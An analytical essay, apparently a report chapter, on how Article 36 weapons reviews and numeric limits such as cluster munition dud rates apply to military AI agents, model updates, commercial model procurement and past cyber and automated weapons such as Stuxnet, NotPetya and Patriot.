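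The new standard was much stricter than the Army's earlier ones. In 1993 GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* reported that the Army allowed a dud rate of up to 5% for artillery bomblets and had a goal but no firm limit for those in rockets. The Army tested the artillery rounds at about room temperature, but in the field bomblets land in mud or catch in trees, and their fuzes age. The Congressional Research Service contrasts the failure rates of 2% to 5% that some manufacturers claim with the 10% to 30% that clearance specialists often report. By the Pentagon's reckoning, only the CBU-105 met the new standard, so the policy ruled out more than 99.9% of a stockpile that in 2004 had held some 728 million submunitions.

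The Army and Navy responded by working on bomblets with better fuzes and self-destruct timers, but these were still in development in 2017. Removing the bomblets was quicker. In December 2008 the Army decided to stop buying a rocket warhead whose bomblets had a dud rate of up to 5%, and it later bought an "alternative warhead" that throws out metal fragments and contains no bomblets. The new warhead is weak against tanks and covers less ground, so gunners have to fire more rockets.

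The 1% limit also had effects abroad, because Congress wrote it into export law. Israel kept American munitions on its territory for use in an emergency, and more than 60% of the cluster munitions among them exceeded the limit, according to a leaked 2008 cable described by the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor. Israeli officials warned that they would have to change their defence doctrine or find a solution to the dud requirement.

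Meeting the standard did not guarantee sales, however. Textron, which made the CBU-105, stopped production in 2016, blaming falling orders and the political difficulty of getting exports approved after Saudi Arabia used the bombs in Yemen.

On 30 November 2017, thirteen months before the deadline for the "unwaiverable" ban, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan signed a memo that "indefinitely delays" it, in the words of Human Rights Watch (2017). Commanders could go on approving the old weapons until enough replacements arrived. The Pentagon said that past budgets had provided too little for replacements and that adversaries had grown stronger, and its officials pointed to a possible war with North Korea.

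The reversal kept a weaker version of the rule for new purchases. A new cluster munition must meet the 1% limit, have four safety features (one of which makes it inoperable within 15 minutes), or fall outside the convention's ban. For the last option, the Pentagon adopted the definition in a treaty that the United States had refused to join, and the BONUS shells qualified under it. In *Cluster Munitions* (2019), the Congressional Research Service asked whether manufacturers would still invest in safer munitions now that the deadline was gone.

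At least one programme survived. On 30 September 2025 the Pentagon gave Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company, a contract for a new artillery shell, the XM1208. Jacobs and Houlahan (2026), two members of Congress, put the contract's ceiling at $829.1 million and the reported purchase at $210 million. In December the Army began looking for American manufacturers able to make 30,000 a year. The shell releases nine bomblets, and its designers aimed for a dud rate below 1%. The Army says the shell has passed all required tests, but The Intercept found no public data on how often it fails in the field.

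The number of bomblets matters at least as much as the failure rate. An 88-bomblet shell leaves about twelve duds at a failure rate of 14%, the highest that an Army study found in 2000, and just under one at 1%. The XM1208 would also leave about one dud, even at the 10% failure rate seen in Lebanon. The convention still bans it because its bomblets burst in the air and spray fragments over an area instead of seeking a single target.

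The limit on exports has fared worse. President Biden waived it at least seven times to send older cluster munitions to Ukraine, according to Basmaci and Chappell's *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy*.

### Why numbers worked better than general rules

Explicit numbers visibly affected what armies bought in the two cluster munition cases, and in the mine protocol they at least set a minimum that manufacturers could build to. The general ban has no comparable record. The United States had reviewed its new weapons since 1974, yet in 1991 its army had rockets that each scattered 644 bomblets, with no firm limit on how many could fail. Most states keep their reviews secret, so reviewers may have demanded safer fuzes in private, but the changes outsiders can see followed treaties, policies and export laws that contained specific numbers.

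One reason is that nobody can evade a figure just by reinterpreting it. An engineer can design to it, an official can copy it into a contract, and a deminer can show that a manufacturer was wrong by counting duds in a field. The general ban leaves more room for argument. Basmaci and Chappell point out that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, condemned Iran's cluster munitions as "inherently indiscriminate" while his own department was buying the XM1208. A government lawyer could defend both positions by pointing to the weapons' different dud rates or to the places where each side fires.

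Reviews can still enforce limits written elsewhere, because a reviewer in a state that has joined Amended Protocol II must apply its figures. It is harder to get funding for new research from such rules. The treaty figures mostly described devices that some manufacturer could already build, and helped those devices spread. The American 1% standard required something that no manufacturer could supply in quantity. It led to research funding, but it couldn't hold commanders to the deadline once the research had missed it. A legal demand for well-aligned agents would be much more like the American case.

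### Where the comparison with AI fails

Timers are unusually easy to regulate. Diplomats and engineers understand "harmless within an hour" the same way. Mines of one model are nearly identical, so the failure rate in a sample is a good guide to the rest, and a mine doesn't acquire new behaviour after delivery. Even so, soft soil and old fuzes were enough to make the test results for bomblets badly misleading.

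An agent that chooses targets has no equivalent of the one-hour limit on drifting mines. A rule might allow one wrongful attack in a thousand, but somebody would have to decide which situations count towards the thousand, and a rate measured in one town might not hold in the next. People would also disagree about which attacks were wrongful, whereas they can usually agree that a bomblet has failed to explode. A rule that avoided these problems by naming a particular mechanism could quickly become outdated, as the Hague rule did when navies moved on from contact mines.

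Some limits on an AI weapon resemble a timer. If states ever agree a treaty on autonomous weapons, it could require a drone to disarm itself within a set number of minutes after losing contact with its operator, much as the Hague delegates required of drifting mines. It could also cap how long the drone searches and how far it flies. Manufacturers could build to these limits and testers could check them. This would create demand for timers, geofences and radio links, but little of the money would go to research on the goals an agent pursues. If a rule set a numerical standard for the agent's own judgement, some armies would probably do what the US Army did with its rockets and buy a weapon without the part that kept failing.

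## Whether AI agents and their updates fall under the duty

An AI agent may be only software that gives advice, so it is less clearly a weapon than a mine or an artillery shell. Article 36 covers it only if it is a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The protocol defines none of these terms, so lawyers have based their tests for them on what states do.

The tests for whether the duty applies do not depend on whether a system is autonomous. Conn (2025) notes in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* that decision-support systems may not count as autonomous weapons because people are still in charge. Conn adds that AI in unarmed military systems could lead to unintended deaths. A system could therefore fall outside a future treaty on autonomous weapons and still need an Article 36 review.

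### How lawyers sort equipment

A weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, which the protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary". Whether an item qualifies depends on intended harm. Buchan asks whether it injures people or damages property in its normal or expected use, and a 1979 US Army regulation similarly requires that it be intended to injure, destroy or disable. An army lorry is not a weapon just because it can kill a pedestrian.

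A weapon system is a weapon and everything integral to it. The Netherlands and Switzerland, in a paper that Buchan quotes, give the example of a missile's targeting sensor, which anyone reviewing the missile also has to consider. Software can also be integral. Israel's Iron Dome air defence system identifies an incoming rocket, predicts whether it will hit a populated area, decides whether to fire and corrects the interceptor's course in flight. Buchan treats all of this as one weapon system because nothing interrupts the process from identifying a target to engaging it.

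The usual test for a means of warfare is whether it has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. This test comes from McClelland's *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36* (2003). McClelland, who reviewed land equipment for the British Army, gave the example of a mine clearance vehicle and also applied the test to communications software. Such software needs a review if it analyses target data and produces a target solution, but not if it only passes data on or maps the positions of military units. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) lists both software for processing target data and data links among the things that need review. Since a data link only passes data on, the official list goes further than McClelland's test.

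Lawyers disagree more about what counts as a method. Buchan defines a method as the general way a force uses a weapon, such as high-altitude bombing or drone swarm attacks, and excludes the tactics of soldiers in the field. McClelland also excludes tactics and rules of engagement, but Lawand and colleagues include both, along with operating procedures. Under their wider definition, a headquarters procedure in which officers act on an AI agent's suggestions could need a review even if the software did not.

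### Five agents

An autonomous attack drone clearly falls under the duty. Its warhead is there to cause harm, and the software that chooses the target is integral to the attack. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) reproduces the American definition of an autonomous weapon, which begins with the words "a weapon system", so the drone falls within even the narrow American policy.

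Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that combine data to recommend targets in Gaza, are harder cases. According to Buchan, Lavender marks people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, while Gospel marks buildings and other structures. A related system, Where's Daddy?, tracks people to their homes. Human analysts check the recommendations and intelligence officers make the final decision.

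None of these systems injures anyone, and people make decisions between the systems' output and any bombing, so they are probably neither weapons nor parts of a weapon system. Buchan concludes that they are means of warfare because they help people find the enemy, but excludes software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate.

Buchan's conclusion seems right for a state that accepts McClelland's test. A government lawyer might object that software that recommends targets has no direct effect, since an officer can reject every name on its list, and that no state conducts a weapons review of its junior analysts, who also recommend targets. But McClelland's mine clearance vehicle injures nobody either, and commanders still decide whom to attack after it has opened a path. If the vehicle's effect is direct enough, so is the software's. As a non-party, Israel has no treaty duty to review these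 systems.

A legal review might not have changed the software much. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, think Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass one. They see the main problem as how forces use the systems, because the volume and speed of the recommendations make it harder to comply with the law. For Where's Daddy?, Buchan would have the reviewer warn commanders that striking people at home risks excessive civilian harm, and require a careful assessment before each attack. These conditions would govern how people use the system without requiring anything of its developers.

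An agent that attacks computer networks is a weapon if it does physical damage, for example by making a turbine tear itself apart. If it only disables a network or deletes data, whether it counts as a weapon depends on the state. Buchan cites Austria, France, Germany, Japan and New Zealand among the states that treat this kind of harm as an attack. CCDCOE's *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare* quotes Australia's position that a cyber capability could need review "in certain circumstances". An agent that only copies files is not a weapon under any of these views, though it could be a means of warfare if the files help officers choose targets. The same agent may be able to copy a file or wipe a disk, so a reviewer would need to know which tools and permissions the force intends to give it.

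A general-purpose language model has no fixed military function. The same model might summarise maintenance manuals and rank targets, so a reviewer has nothing to classify until a force gives it a job. *AI as Military Commander* (Tolevska, 2026), a law student's essay, describes possible jobs that include proposing courses of action and helping to acquire targets. Finding targets makes the system a means of warfare by McClelland's test. Proposing a course of action is less clear, because a plan that names a bridge to bomb contributes to targeting in much the same way as Gospel does, but a comparison of two routes for a supply convoy does not.

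The example is plausible. Tolevska cites a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report for the claim that the United States used a language model to support decisions in its strikes on Iran. The report's headline names the model's developer, Anthropic.

A logistics agent that schedules lorries and orders spare parts would normally fall outside the duty. For items such as a new radio, British reviewers write a "non-review", a recorded decision that Article 36 does not apply. They still have to consider whether the item changes the performance of other equipment enough for that equipment to need a new review. The boundary is blurred here too, because an army needs fuel to advance just as it needs minefields cleared. But the word "direct" has to exclude something, or the duty would cover everything an army buys, including beds.

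### What the United States leaves out

A party to the protocol must review targeting software whether it is part of a weapon system or a separate means of warfare. The distinction matters a great deal in the United States, which reviews only weapons and weapon systems. The 1979 Army regulation restricted a weapon system to components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect". A Pentagon working group later proposed a definition, reproduced by Lawand and colleagues, that mentions emerging technologies but keeps essentially the same restriction.

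Read literally, that restriction excludes headquarters software that recommends targets to an officer. The US military could therefore put an American version of Lavender into service without a weapons review and still comply with the policy. The restriction might even seem to exclude a drone's targeting software, which injures nobody by itself, but the American definition of an autonomous weapon covers the whole machine.

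Other states define the scope of review differently. Denmark reviews delivery systems as well as weapons. Australia's 2005 instruction counted "targeting devices" as weapons, and Norway's 2003 directive covered any means of warfare particularly suited for use in combat. Wording like this could cover targeting software without any argument about the word "means". But few states have published their rules, and these examples show little about what the other parties would do.

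### When an update makes a system new

Article 36 applies only to new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Second-hand purchases count as new but, according to McClelland, weapons that a state already had in service when it joined the protocol do not. An upgrade can make an old weapon new if it changes what the weapon can do, but not if it only makes the weapon lighter so that soldiers can move it more easily.

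Buchan takes the same view of AI and requires a fresh review only after a material change. Buchan cites the Tallinn Manual, an expert handbook on international law in cyberspace, in support. A new review is needed if a military changes software that defends its own networks so that it pursues attackers into theirs, but not if engineers make a drone smaller to save fuel. Buchan expressly rejects the idea that AI systems need continuous review throughout their service life.

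Buchan attributes that idea to the legal scholars Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders, and to the Australian armed forces. Copeland, also an Australian military lawyer, describes it in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024). Lawyers would advise the designers at the start, determine whether the system is lawful before anyone uses it in conflict, and monitor it afterwards. In a further "functional" step, testers would run the software through realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactics to see whether it can follow the rules on targeting. In March 2024 Australia planned to test this step over the next 12 to 24 months.

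The two sides are closer than they seem. The Australian Department of Defence requires a legal review of "new or materially modified" weapons before they enter service, which nearly matches Buchan's wording of the threshold. Copeland says that states "may" adopt the longer review and does not claim that Article 36 requires it. The text of Article 36 supports Buchan's reading, since a system that nobody has changed is hard to call new. But a force cannot tell whether a learning system has materially changed unless someone keeps checking it.

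Lawand and colleagues also offer a middle way, calling for another review when new evidence emerges about a weapon's performance or effects, even after the state has bought it. If an AI system repeatedly misidentified vehicles, that evidence could reopen its review even if its software had not changed since approval.

The threshold is hardest to apply to systems that keep learning while in use. If a drone adjusts itself slightly every day, no single adjustment may be material, but after a year it may behave quite differently. It makes more sense to compare the drone with the version the reviewer approved than with the previous day's. Lundgren and Wood think such systems almost certainly cannot undergo the testing that armed forces need to do before fielding a weapon. If so, armed forces will have to let systems learn only between versions, and the legal problem will be how to treat updates.

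### A vendor that replaces the model every four months

Suppose an army approves an agent that identifies military vehicles in drone footage. In tests, the agent wrongly flagged 1% of civilian vehicles as military, by day and by night, so the reviewer allowed it to operate around the clock. Four months later, the vendor replaces the agent's underlying model, but its interface and task stay the same.

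Of every 10,000 civilian vehicles the agent observes, 9,000 pass by day and 1,000 by night. The old model would wrongly flag 100 of them. The new one wrongly flags 0.3% by day (27) and 4% by night (40), for a total of 67. The vendor can truthfully advertise a third fewer errors, although errors at night have quadrupled from 10 to 40.

That is a material change by any of the tests. The UK Ministry of Defence reviews a system again after any change in its use or capability, and this agent has become much worse at telling civilian vehicles from military ones in the dark. But nobody would know that without testing it separately by day and by night. Engineers usually know which properties they have changed when they make a drone lighter, but they may not when they replace a model. A reviewer therefore has good reason to treat every model replacement as material until tests show otherwise.

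Reviewers may struggle to keep up with updates to AI agents. McClelland notes that some weapon systems stay in service for more than 15 to 20 years. A hypothetical agent that lasts 15 years and gets three new models a year would need 45 decisions about whether to review it again. If each led to a full review, this one agent would fill the yearly caseload of Sweden's review delegation. Armed forces already face a similar problem with hardware. According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, the kind of rapid innovation seen on the front line in Ukraine strains American policy on weapons reviews.

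British lawyers handle urgent purchases by giving advice orally if necessary and writing it up later, which saves time on paperwork but not on tests. The army could instead keep the old model and go without the vendor's improvements and security fixes. It could also approve future updates in advance if each one passes a fixed set of tests, with separate limits for day and night. This would give the vendor numerical targets, as the mine protocol did for manufacturers, though a vendor could also tune the model to the tests. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, has its own rules on re-approval.

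Users can also make a system new without changing the model. Project Maven began as an American tool for analysing video, and according to Assaad and Dorsey, its operators experimented with it until they could use it for targeting. They argue that such a change calls for a new review. With a general-purpose agent, an officer could make a similar change in an afternoon just by connecting it to a different database or giving it a different instruction, and a force that checks only the vendor's updates would miss it.

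### Buying a commercial model

Article 36 binds states, so a company that trains a language model has no duty under it. The duty falls on the state that considers buying the model for a use the article covers, and that state cannot use the seller's or an ally's legal opinion in place of its own. The UK reviews equipment even when another country's forces already use it, because states have different obligations and sometimes interpret the same obligation differently.

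The buyer may still use the seller's evidence. Lawand and colleagues advise states to obtain all the relevant data before they buy, and to give reviewers the power to order further tests. McClelland warns that manufacturers emphasize a weapon's strengths in their documents, and that foreign sellers may hold back scientific details to protect trade secrets or national security. Even so, McClelland thinks sellers' reports could be enough for a review if they covered the legal criteria.

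Test reports on a commercial language model are unlikely to show how it performs on military tasks. Its developer may have tested it thoroughly on programming and office work but never on whether it can tell a troop carrier from a school bus. An army that buys the model can run those tests itself, but the results hold only for the version it tested. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company can change it at any time. If the army has its own copy, it can keep that copy unchanged, but it then has to maintain it.

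A reviewer who takes the duty seriously therefore has reason to want certain terms in the contract, such as a fixed version, notice of any change, access for testers and the right to refuse an update. Assaad and Dorsey want states to go further and make companies demonstrate compliance before a sale. This is a real demand for control, and it can follow fairly directly from the law. But it gives the army control over its supplier, and a bank that depended on the same model might ask for most of the same terms, even though Article 36 doesn't apply to banks.

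### Which agents escape

In states that have joined the protocol, the duty covers agents that attack, whether with explosives or with code that does enough harm to count as an attack. On the better reading, it also covers agents that recommend targets for people to approve, and planning agents if their output names what to attack. It does not cover agents that manage supplies, maintain vehicles, translate documents or write ordinary software, however capable they are. In the United States, the duty also excludes agents that recommend targets. These exclusions leave a serious gap in the argument, because they cover the military jobs that a general-purpose model can most easily take on.

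Because the classification depends on use, a force can also keep an agent outside the duty by describing its job differently. An agent that ranks "areas of interest" does much the same work as one that ranks targets. A careful reviewer would ask how officers use the ranking, but only if someone submits the system for review. McClelland observed that project managers change posts every two or three years and need regular reminders of the review requirement. A headquarters that adds a language model to its software subscription may not have a project manager to receive those reminders.

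## How reviews have treated software and cyber tools

Armed forces began reviewing software long before they had AI agents. This software was mostly cyber tools, which disrupt, damage or take over an enemy's computers. Like AI agents, these tools are code that engineers can change within hours and that may act without supervision once released. Reviews of cyber tools are the closest precedent for how reviewers will treat AI, although much of the record is secret.

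### The American rules

The U.S. Air Force's *Legal Reviews of Weapons and Cyber Capabilities* (2011) contains the first American rules written for cyber tools. It required a lawyer to review every "cyber capability", meaning a device or piece of software intended to disrupt, damage or destroy an adversary's computer systems, data or activities. The review had to take place before the Air Force acquired the tool for use in a military operation, and modified tools also needed a review. Software intended only to give access to an adversary's system for copying data was exempt.

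The unit requesting a review had to describe the tool, its intended use and its expected effects, and supply any tests or computer models of those effects. The lawyer then checked whether the tool was specifically banned, whether it would cause superfluous injury, and whether it could be directed at a specific military objective. If it could not be, the lawyer also had to ask whether it would affect military and civilian objects without distinction. This sequence follows point (b) of Article 51(4) and gives the lawyer little occasion to consider point (c). A careful lawyer could still raise point (c) when checking for a specific ban, but on a literal reading, a program that users could not contain after launch would pass review as long as they could aim it.

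The U.S. Air Force replaced these rules in *The Law of War* (2018) and loosened two of them. A minor modification no longer needs a review, and harm to civilians counts only if it amounts to damage or "a significant adverse effect". The 2011 text counted any effect. The new instruction also states that cyber capabilities are not weapons, though they still need a review. In the rare cases where circumstances rule out an early review, a lawyer must complete the review before anyone uses the tool in a military operation.

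A minor modification is a change that is needed to deploy, employ, control or recover a tool and that leaves its intended effects the same. Exempting such changes from review makes sense for an update that keeps a program running on a newer version of Windows. But the exemption could also cover a change in how a program spreads from one computer to the next, because spreading is part of deployment and the intended damage would be the same. How a program spreads may matter more to civilians than anything else about it.

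The U.S. Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (Army Regulation 27-53, 2019) covers a cyber capability only if it amounts to a cyber weapon, though the regulation expressly includes off-the-shelf purchases and rapid fielding. The Air Force would therefore have to review a program that deletes an enemy's files, but the Army would have to do so only if somebody first decided that the program was a weapon. Davis writes in *Air Force Cyber Law Primer* that the Pentagon essentially leaves each service to decide which cyber capabilities need a review.

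An AI agent built to attack networks would fall under the Air Force's review rules. If it could both copy and delete files, it would not qualify for the exemption for software whose only purpose is to provide access. The rules would not cover software that recommends targets, because it does nothing to an enemy's computers.

### Why cyber reviews became lighter and faster

Some of the lawyers who worked with the 2011 rules thought them unworkable. Two of them were Gary Brown, a former senior legal adviser at US Cyber Command, and Andrew Metcalf, the senior legal adviser at the Marine Corps' cyber command. In *Easier Said Than Done* (2014), they interpreted the rules as requiring a new review whenever anyone changed a line of code, which could happen dozens of times during one operation. They also cited press reports of 231 American offensive cyber operations in 2011. At two dozen changes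 each, those operations would have needed more than 5,500 reviews that year, although some may have been espionage and therefore exempt.

Brown and Metcalf doubted that anyone could write a good threshold for repeat reviews. A rule based on the number of changed lines would be objective but useless, since changing one line can transform a program, while changing a thousand can leave it doing the same thing. If a rule exempts trivial changes, a lawyer has to decide which changes are trivial. The Air Force adopted a rule of the second kind four years later.

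Some operations involve no tool that a lawyer could review. In 2000, a man whose job application had failed flooded a town in Queensland, Australia, with sewage by using login details from earlier work to send commands to a working control system. Brown and Metcalf argue that when a skilled person causes the harm, lawyers can usefully review only the operation. AI agents change this because their skill is part of a product that the armed force has built or bought, which a reviewer can examine.

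Their remedy is to call something a weapon only if its primary purpose is to kill, injure, damage or destroy. Everything else would go through the legal check that American forces already make of each planned operation, in which a lawyer considers the tool together with its target. They concede that a force could then waste money developing tools it can never lawfully use, so they suggest that states review broad methods in advance. A state might decide, for instance, that it is unlawful to distribute harmful code by an uncontrolled worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Such a ruling would do more to contain cyber tools than thousands of reviews of small edits, because developers would know about it before they started.

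Under Rule 110 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a non-binding manual by international experts, all states must make sure that their cyber weapons comply with the law of war, but only parties to Additional Protocol I must conduct a formal review that starts at the study stage. *Scenario 10*, a worked example from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, reports that most of the experts thought other states could simply consult the legal adviser at the relevant level of command. The Air Force's rules similarly let its top lawyer delegate cyber reviews to the lawyers of its major commands, who know the operation well but also work for the commander who wants the tool.

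Germany is a party, so it cannot replace the review with informal advice, but its practice has moved in a similar direction. In a 2021 position paper, the German government accepts the duty to review new means and methods of cyber warfare. It adds that a cyber tool usually exploits weaknesses specific to one target, so engineers often develop it while planners prepare the operation. The review may then overlap with the separate duty to take precautions in attack. The paper lists several possible precautions: mapping the target's network beforehand, building in a deactivation mechanism, and configuring the tool to affect only the target.

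The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), by Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano, suggests that the German approach could also be useful for AI systems. It would suit an agent that a force builds for a single mission, because the lawyer would be involved while engineers were still making choices. It suits a general-purpose model much less well, because a company may finish training the model long before any officer has an operation in mind. By then a lawyer can influence only the instructions, tools and permissions that the force gives the model.

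### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Stuxnet was a worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. It spread through memory sticks and computer networks. According to Brown and Metcalf, it checked whether each computer controlled centrifuges of the kind Iran was thought to use. On those that did, it made the centrifuges speed up and slow down abruptly until they broke, while Iranian monitoring software showed normal readings. It did no apparent damage to other computers.

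Security researchers who analysed the code found two more limits. A copy on a memory stick would infect no more than three computers, and the worm would stop spreading on 24 June 2012. It still reached about 100,000 computers by late September 2010, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. According to a Lawfare commentary on press accounts of the operation, a coding error eventually let the worm loose, but little physical damage followed. The limits on where Stuxnet could spread had failed, but the check on what it could damage still worked.

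Most lawyers treat that check as decisive. The German government considers malware that spreads widely into civilian systems consistent with the duty to distinguish if it damages only a specific military target. The Tallinn experts said the same of "Stuxnet-like" malware. Brown and Metcalf call the worm that delivered Stuxnet indiscriminate, but deny that delivery alone was an attack. CCDCOE's analysis adds that any effect on civilian computers must not exceed inconvenience. It also holds that an effective kill switch, which lets the attacker halt the spread, would help show that such a program is not indiscriminate by nature. None of these views settles whether Iran's centrifuges were a lawful target.

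Nobody has published a legal review of Stuxnet, and the evidence that one took place is inferred from the worm's design. Defense One's *Stuxnet cyberattack called responsible* (2012) reports the personal opinion of Brown, then still at Cyber Command, that "it looked like lawyers had been involved", because the worm did no damage until it met conditions found only in Iran. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, drew the same conclusion in Smithsonian Magazine's *Richard Clarke on Who Was Behind the Stuxnet Attack*. In the interview, as quoted by Lawfare, Clarke said the worm felt as if "a team of Washington lawyers" had written or governed it, and explained that such lawyers try to limit collateral damage. Clarke also credited lawyers with the expiry date, but neither he nor Brown described having seen a review.

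Secrecy explains the target check at least as well as legal advice does. A worm that broke machinery in factories around the world would soon have been caught, and its makers wanted to avoid that enough to build in false readings. The expiry date is somewhat better evidence of legal advice, since it shut down a weapon that might still have worked, but it could also have been meant to limit political embarrassment. It is doubtful that the Pentagon's review rules applied. The worm seems to have appeared in mid-2009, two years before the Air Force had rules for cyber tools, and the New York Times described it as part of a covert American operation. If lawyers did shape Stuxnet, they may have done so while vetting that operation, without any weapons review.

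NotPetya had almost none of these limits. On 27 June 2017 its makers released it through an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes. It spread through company networks using stolen passwords and a flaw in Windows, and it scrambled data on the computers it infected, regardless of what they were used for. It looked like ransomware but included no workable way to recover the files. Defenders found that a file with a particular name would protect a single computer, but nobody could switch the program off everywhere at once.

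NotPetya spread abroad through companies with offices in Ukraine. It crippled the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and hit Russian firms, including the oil company Rosneft. The White House later estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. In February 2018 the American and British governments blamed the Russian military for the attack. Russia denied responsibility.

Germany's paper treats the use of viruses designed to spread their harmful effects uncontrollably as an indiscriminate attack, and NotPetya would fail that test. The program could not distinguish military computers from civilian ones. Its release through an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program, arguably aimed it at Ukraine, but a country's taxpayers are not a military objective.

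It is unknown whether a Russian lawyer ever examined NotPetya. If Russia made it for its conflict with Ukraine, Article 36 probably applied, because Russia is a party to the protocol. According to DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, a British government review accuses Russia of not assessing the legality of cyber operations that have caused widespread collateral damage. Britain is a rival of Russia, and it has shown no evidence from inside the Russian system to support the accusation.

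Stuxnet and NotPetya offer little support for the claim that a duty to review produces careful weapons. If the usual attributions are right, a state with no treaty duty to review weapons helped build Stuxnet, the more careful of the two, while a state with that duty built the reckless NotPetya. Their makers' different aims are a simpler explanation. Stuxnet's makers wanted to break particular machines without being noticed, whereas NotPetya's makers apparently wanted disruption across Ukraine. Target checks would have defeated NotPetya's purpose, so only a reviewer with the power to stop the operation could have made a difference.

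### Software inside conventional weapons: Patriot and Phalanx

Many conventional weapons also depend on software to identify targets. Under the Air Force's 2018 instruction, every request for a review should include a description of the guidance process. The best-documented failures of such software involve Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In automatic mode, Patriot can classify a target and fire at it unless its crew intervenes.

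On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot, after the system misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile.

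A British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too general, because they were based on missiles from all over the world rather than those Iraq might have had. The board also pointed to a probable failure of the Tornado's identification equipment, the battery's lack of communication links, and the training of the crew, who had about a minute to decide and had been taught to react quickly to generic threats.

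In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This made sense for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Software that mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. The panel called for better identification of friendly aircraft, better links between batteries and the wider air picture, and more control for operators. The Army later changed Patriot's software, training and operating procedures.

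In the published account, these changes came from accident investigators and technical advisers, and weapons reviewers played no part. This is unsurprising, because the ban on indiscriminate weapons protects civilians, and killing an allied pilot by mistake breaks no rule that a reviewer applies. The same error could have destroyed an airliner, which would have been a legal matter. But the Army had an urgent reason to fix Patriot regardless of the law, because its own pilots and its allies' had to fly past it.

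Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships against missiles, has a similar history. It can detect, track and fire at targets by itself. In February 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at chaff, metal strips a nearby battleship had released to confuse enemy radar, and several rounds hit the battleship. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target, and both crew members ejected safely. Navies kept the gun, and they rely on crews to decide when to switch on its automatic mode and to stop it when something goes wrong.

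A strict legal review might have led to much the same measures. According to the Lieber Institute, American reviewers who find a weapon lawful also assess restrictions on its use and can recommend training, doctrine or rules of engagement. To an outsider, the results of such advice would look the same as an army's ordinary response to an accident.

### What secrecy hides

The public rules and the main specialist accounts contain no documented case of a review that rejected, delayed or restricted a system because of its software. Such a case would help to settle how strict reviews are. Neither Vestner and Borgesano nor Goussac and Liivoja, who all write about how lawyers should review military software, give an example. Cases may exist in government files, but no public case supports the claim that reviews have already forced militaries to build more controllable software.

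Outright rejections are probably rare, because software can easily pass the legal test. CCDCOE reports that the Tallinn experts expected that cyber tools would rarely violate the ban on indiscriminate weapons. Brown and Metcalf found it hard to imagine a cyber technique that nobody could use lawfully, and concluded that the result of reviewing a technique in general is largely predetermined.

The Air Force's international law office must keep permanent records of its weapon and cyber reviews, and it receives a copy when a command's lawyer conducts a cyber review. Tools in special access programmes, the Pentagon's most tightly guarded projects, go to the Air Force's General Counsel instead. The service could therefore publish how many tools it reviewed in a year and how many it sent back, without describing any of them. In a Lieber Institute article, Goussac and Liivoja argue for the smaller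 step of being open about how states carry out reviews, even when they cannot reveal the results.

Defenders of reviews have a good explanation for the lack of public rejections, which is that the most useful legal advice changes a tool before its formal review. If a lawyer tells engineers at the start that their worm needs a target check, they add one, and the finished tool passes. If lawyers in one air force get 30 of every 100 tools redesigned this way, and lawyers in another approve whatever they receive, both air forces will record no rejections. US Air Force rules make such early advice possible by calling for reviews at the earliest possible stage, including research and development.

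The reply shows that strict reviews are compatible with the public record, but it is not evidence that they happen. Better evidence would be a design limit that made a weapon less useful to its owner and that secrecy, safety or cost could not explain. Stuxnet's expiry date comes closest, but it is ambiguous. Engineers also set requirements. The file for an Air Force cyber review may include an evaluation under the Pentagon's technical assurance standard for network attack tools, so a safeguard in the final product could come from that standard, a lawyer or a cautious programmer.

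Secrecy also limits how much demand for research reviews can create. Manufacturers could read the mine protocol's failure limits and design to them. When a reviewer privately tells one contractor to add a kill switch, its competitors and the university laboratories that might have worked on the problem do not learn what the law requires. Even if reviewers are as strict as their defenders believe, they can steer research outside classified programmes only if someone publishes requirements based on their objections.

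## What evidence a learning system can give a reviewer

Reviewers can only judge a weapon on evidence of what it will do in its normal or expected use. For a rocket such as the Orkan, much of that evidence is in the firing tables, which show how widely shots scatter. Nobody can draw up an equally complete table for a system that learned its behaviour from data, because too many conditions affect that behaviour and the system's makers may not know which ones matter.

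Goussac and Liivoja conclude in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* that reviews of military AI are essential but insufficient. They are essential partly because the law requires them, and partly because military AI, unlike nuclear and chemical weapons, has no international verification regime. A national review is therefore a state's main way of showing others that it can use its AI lawfully.

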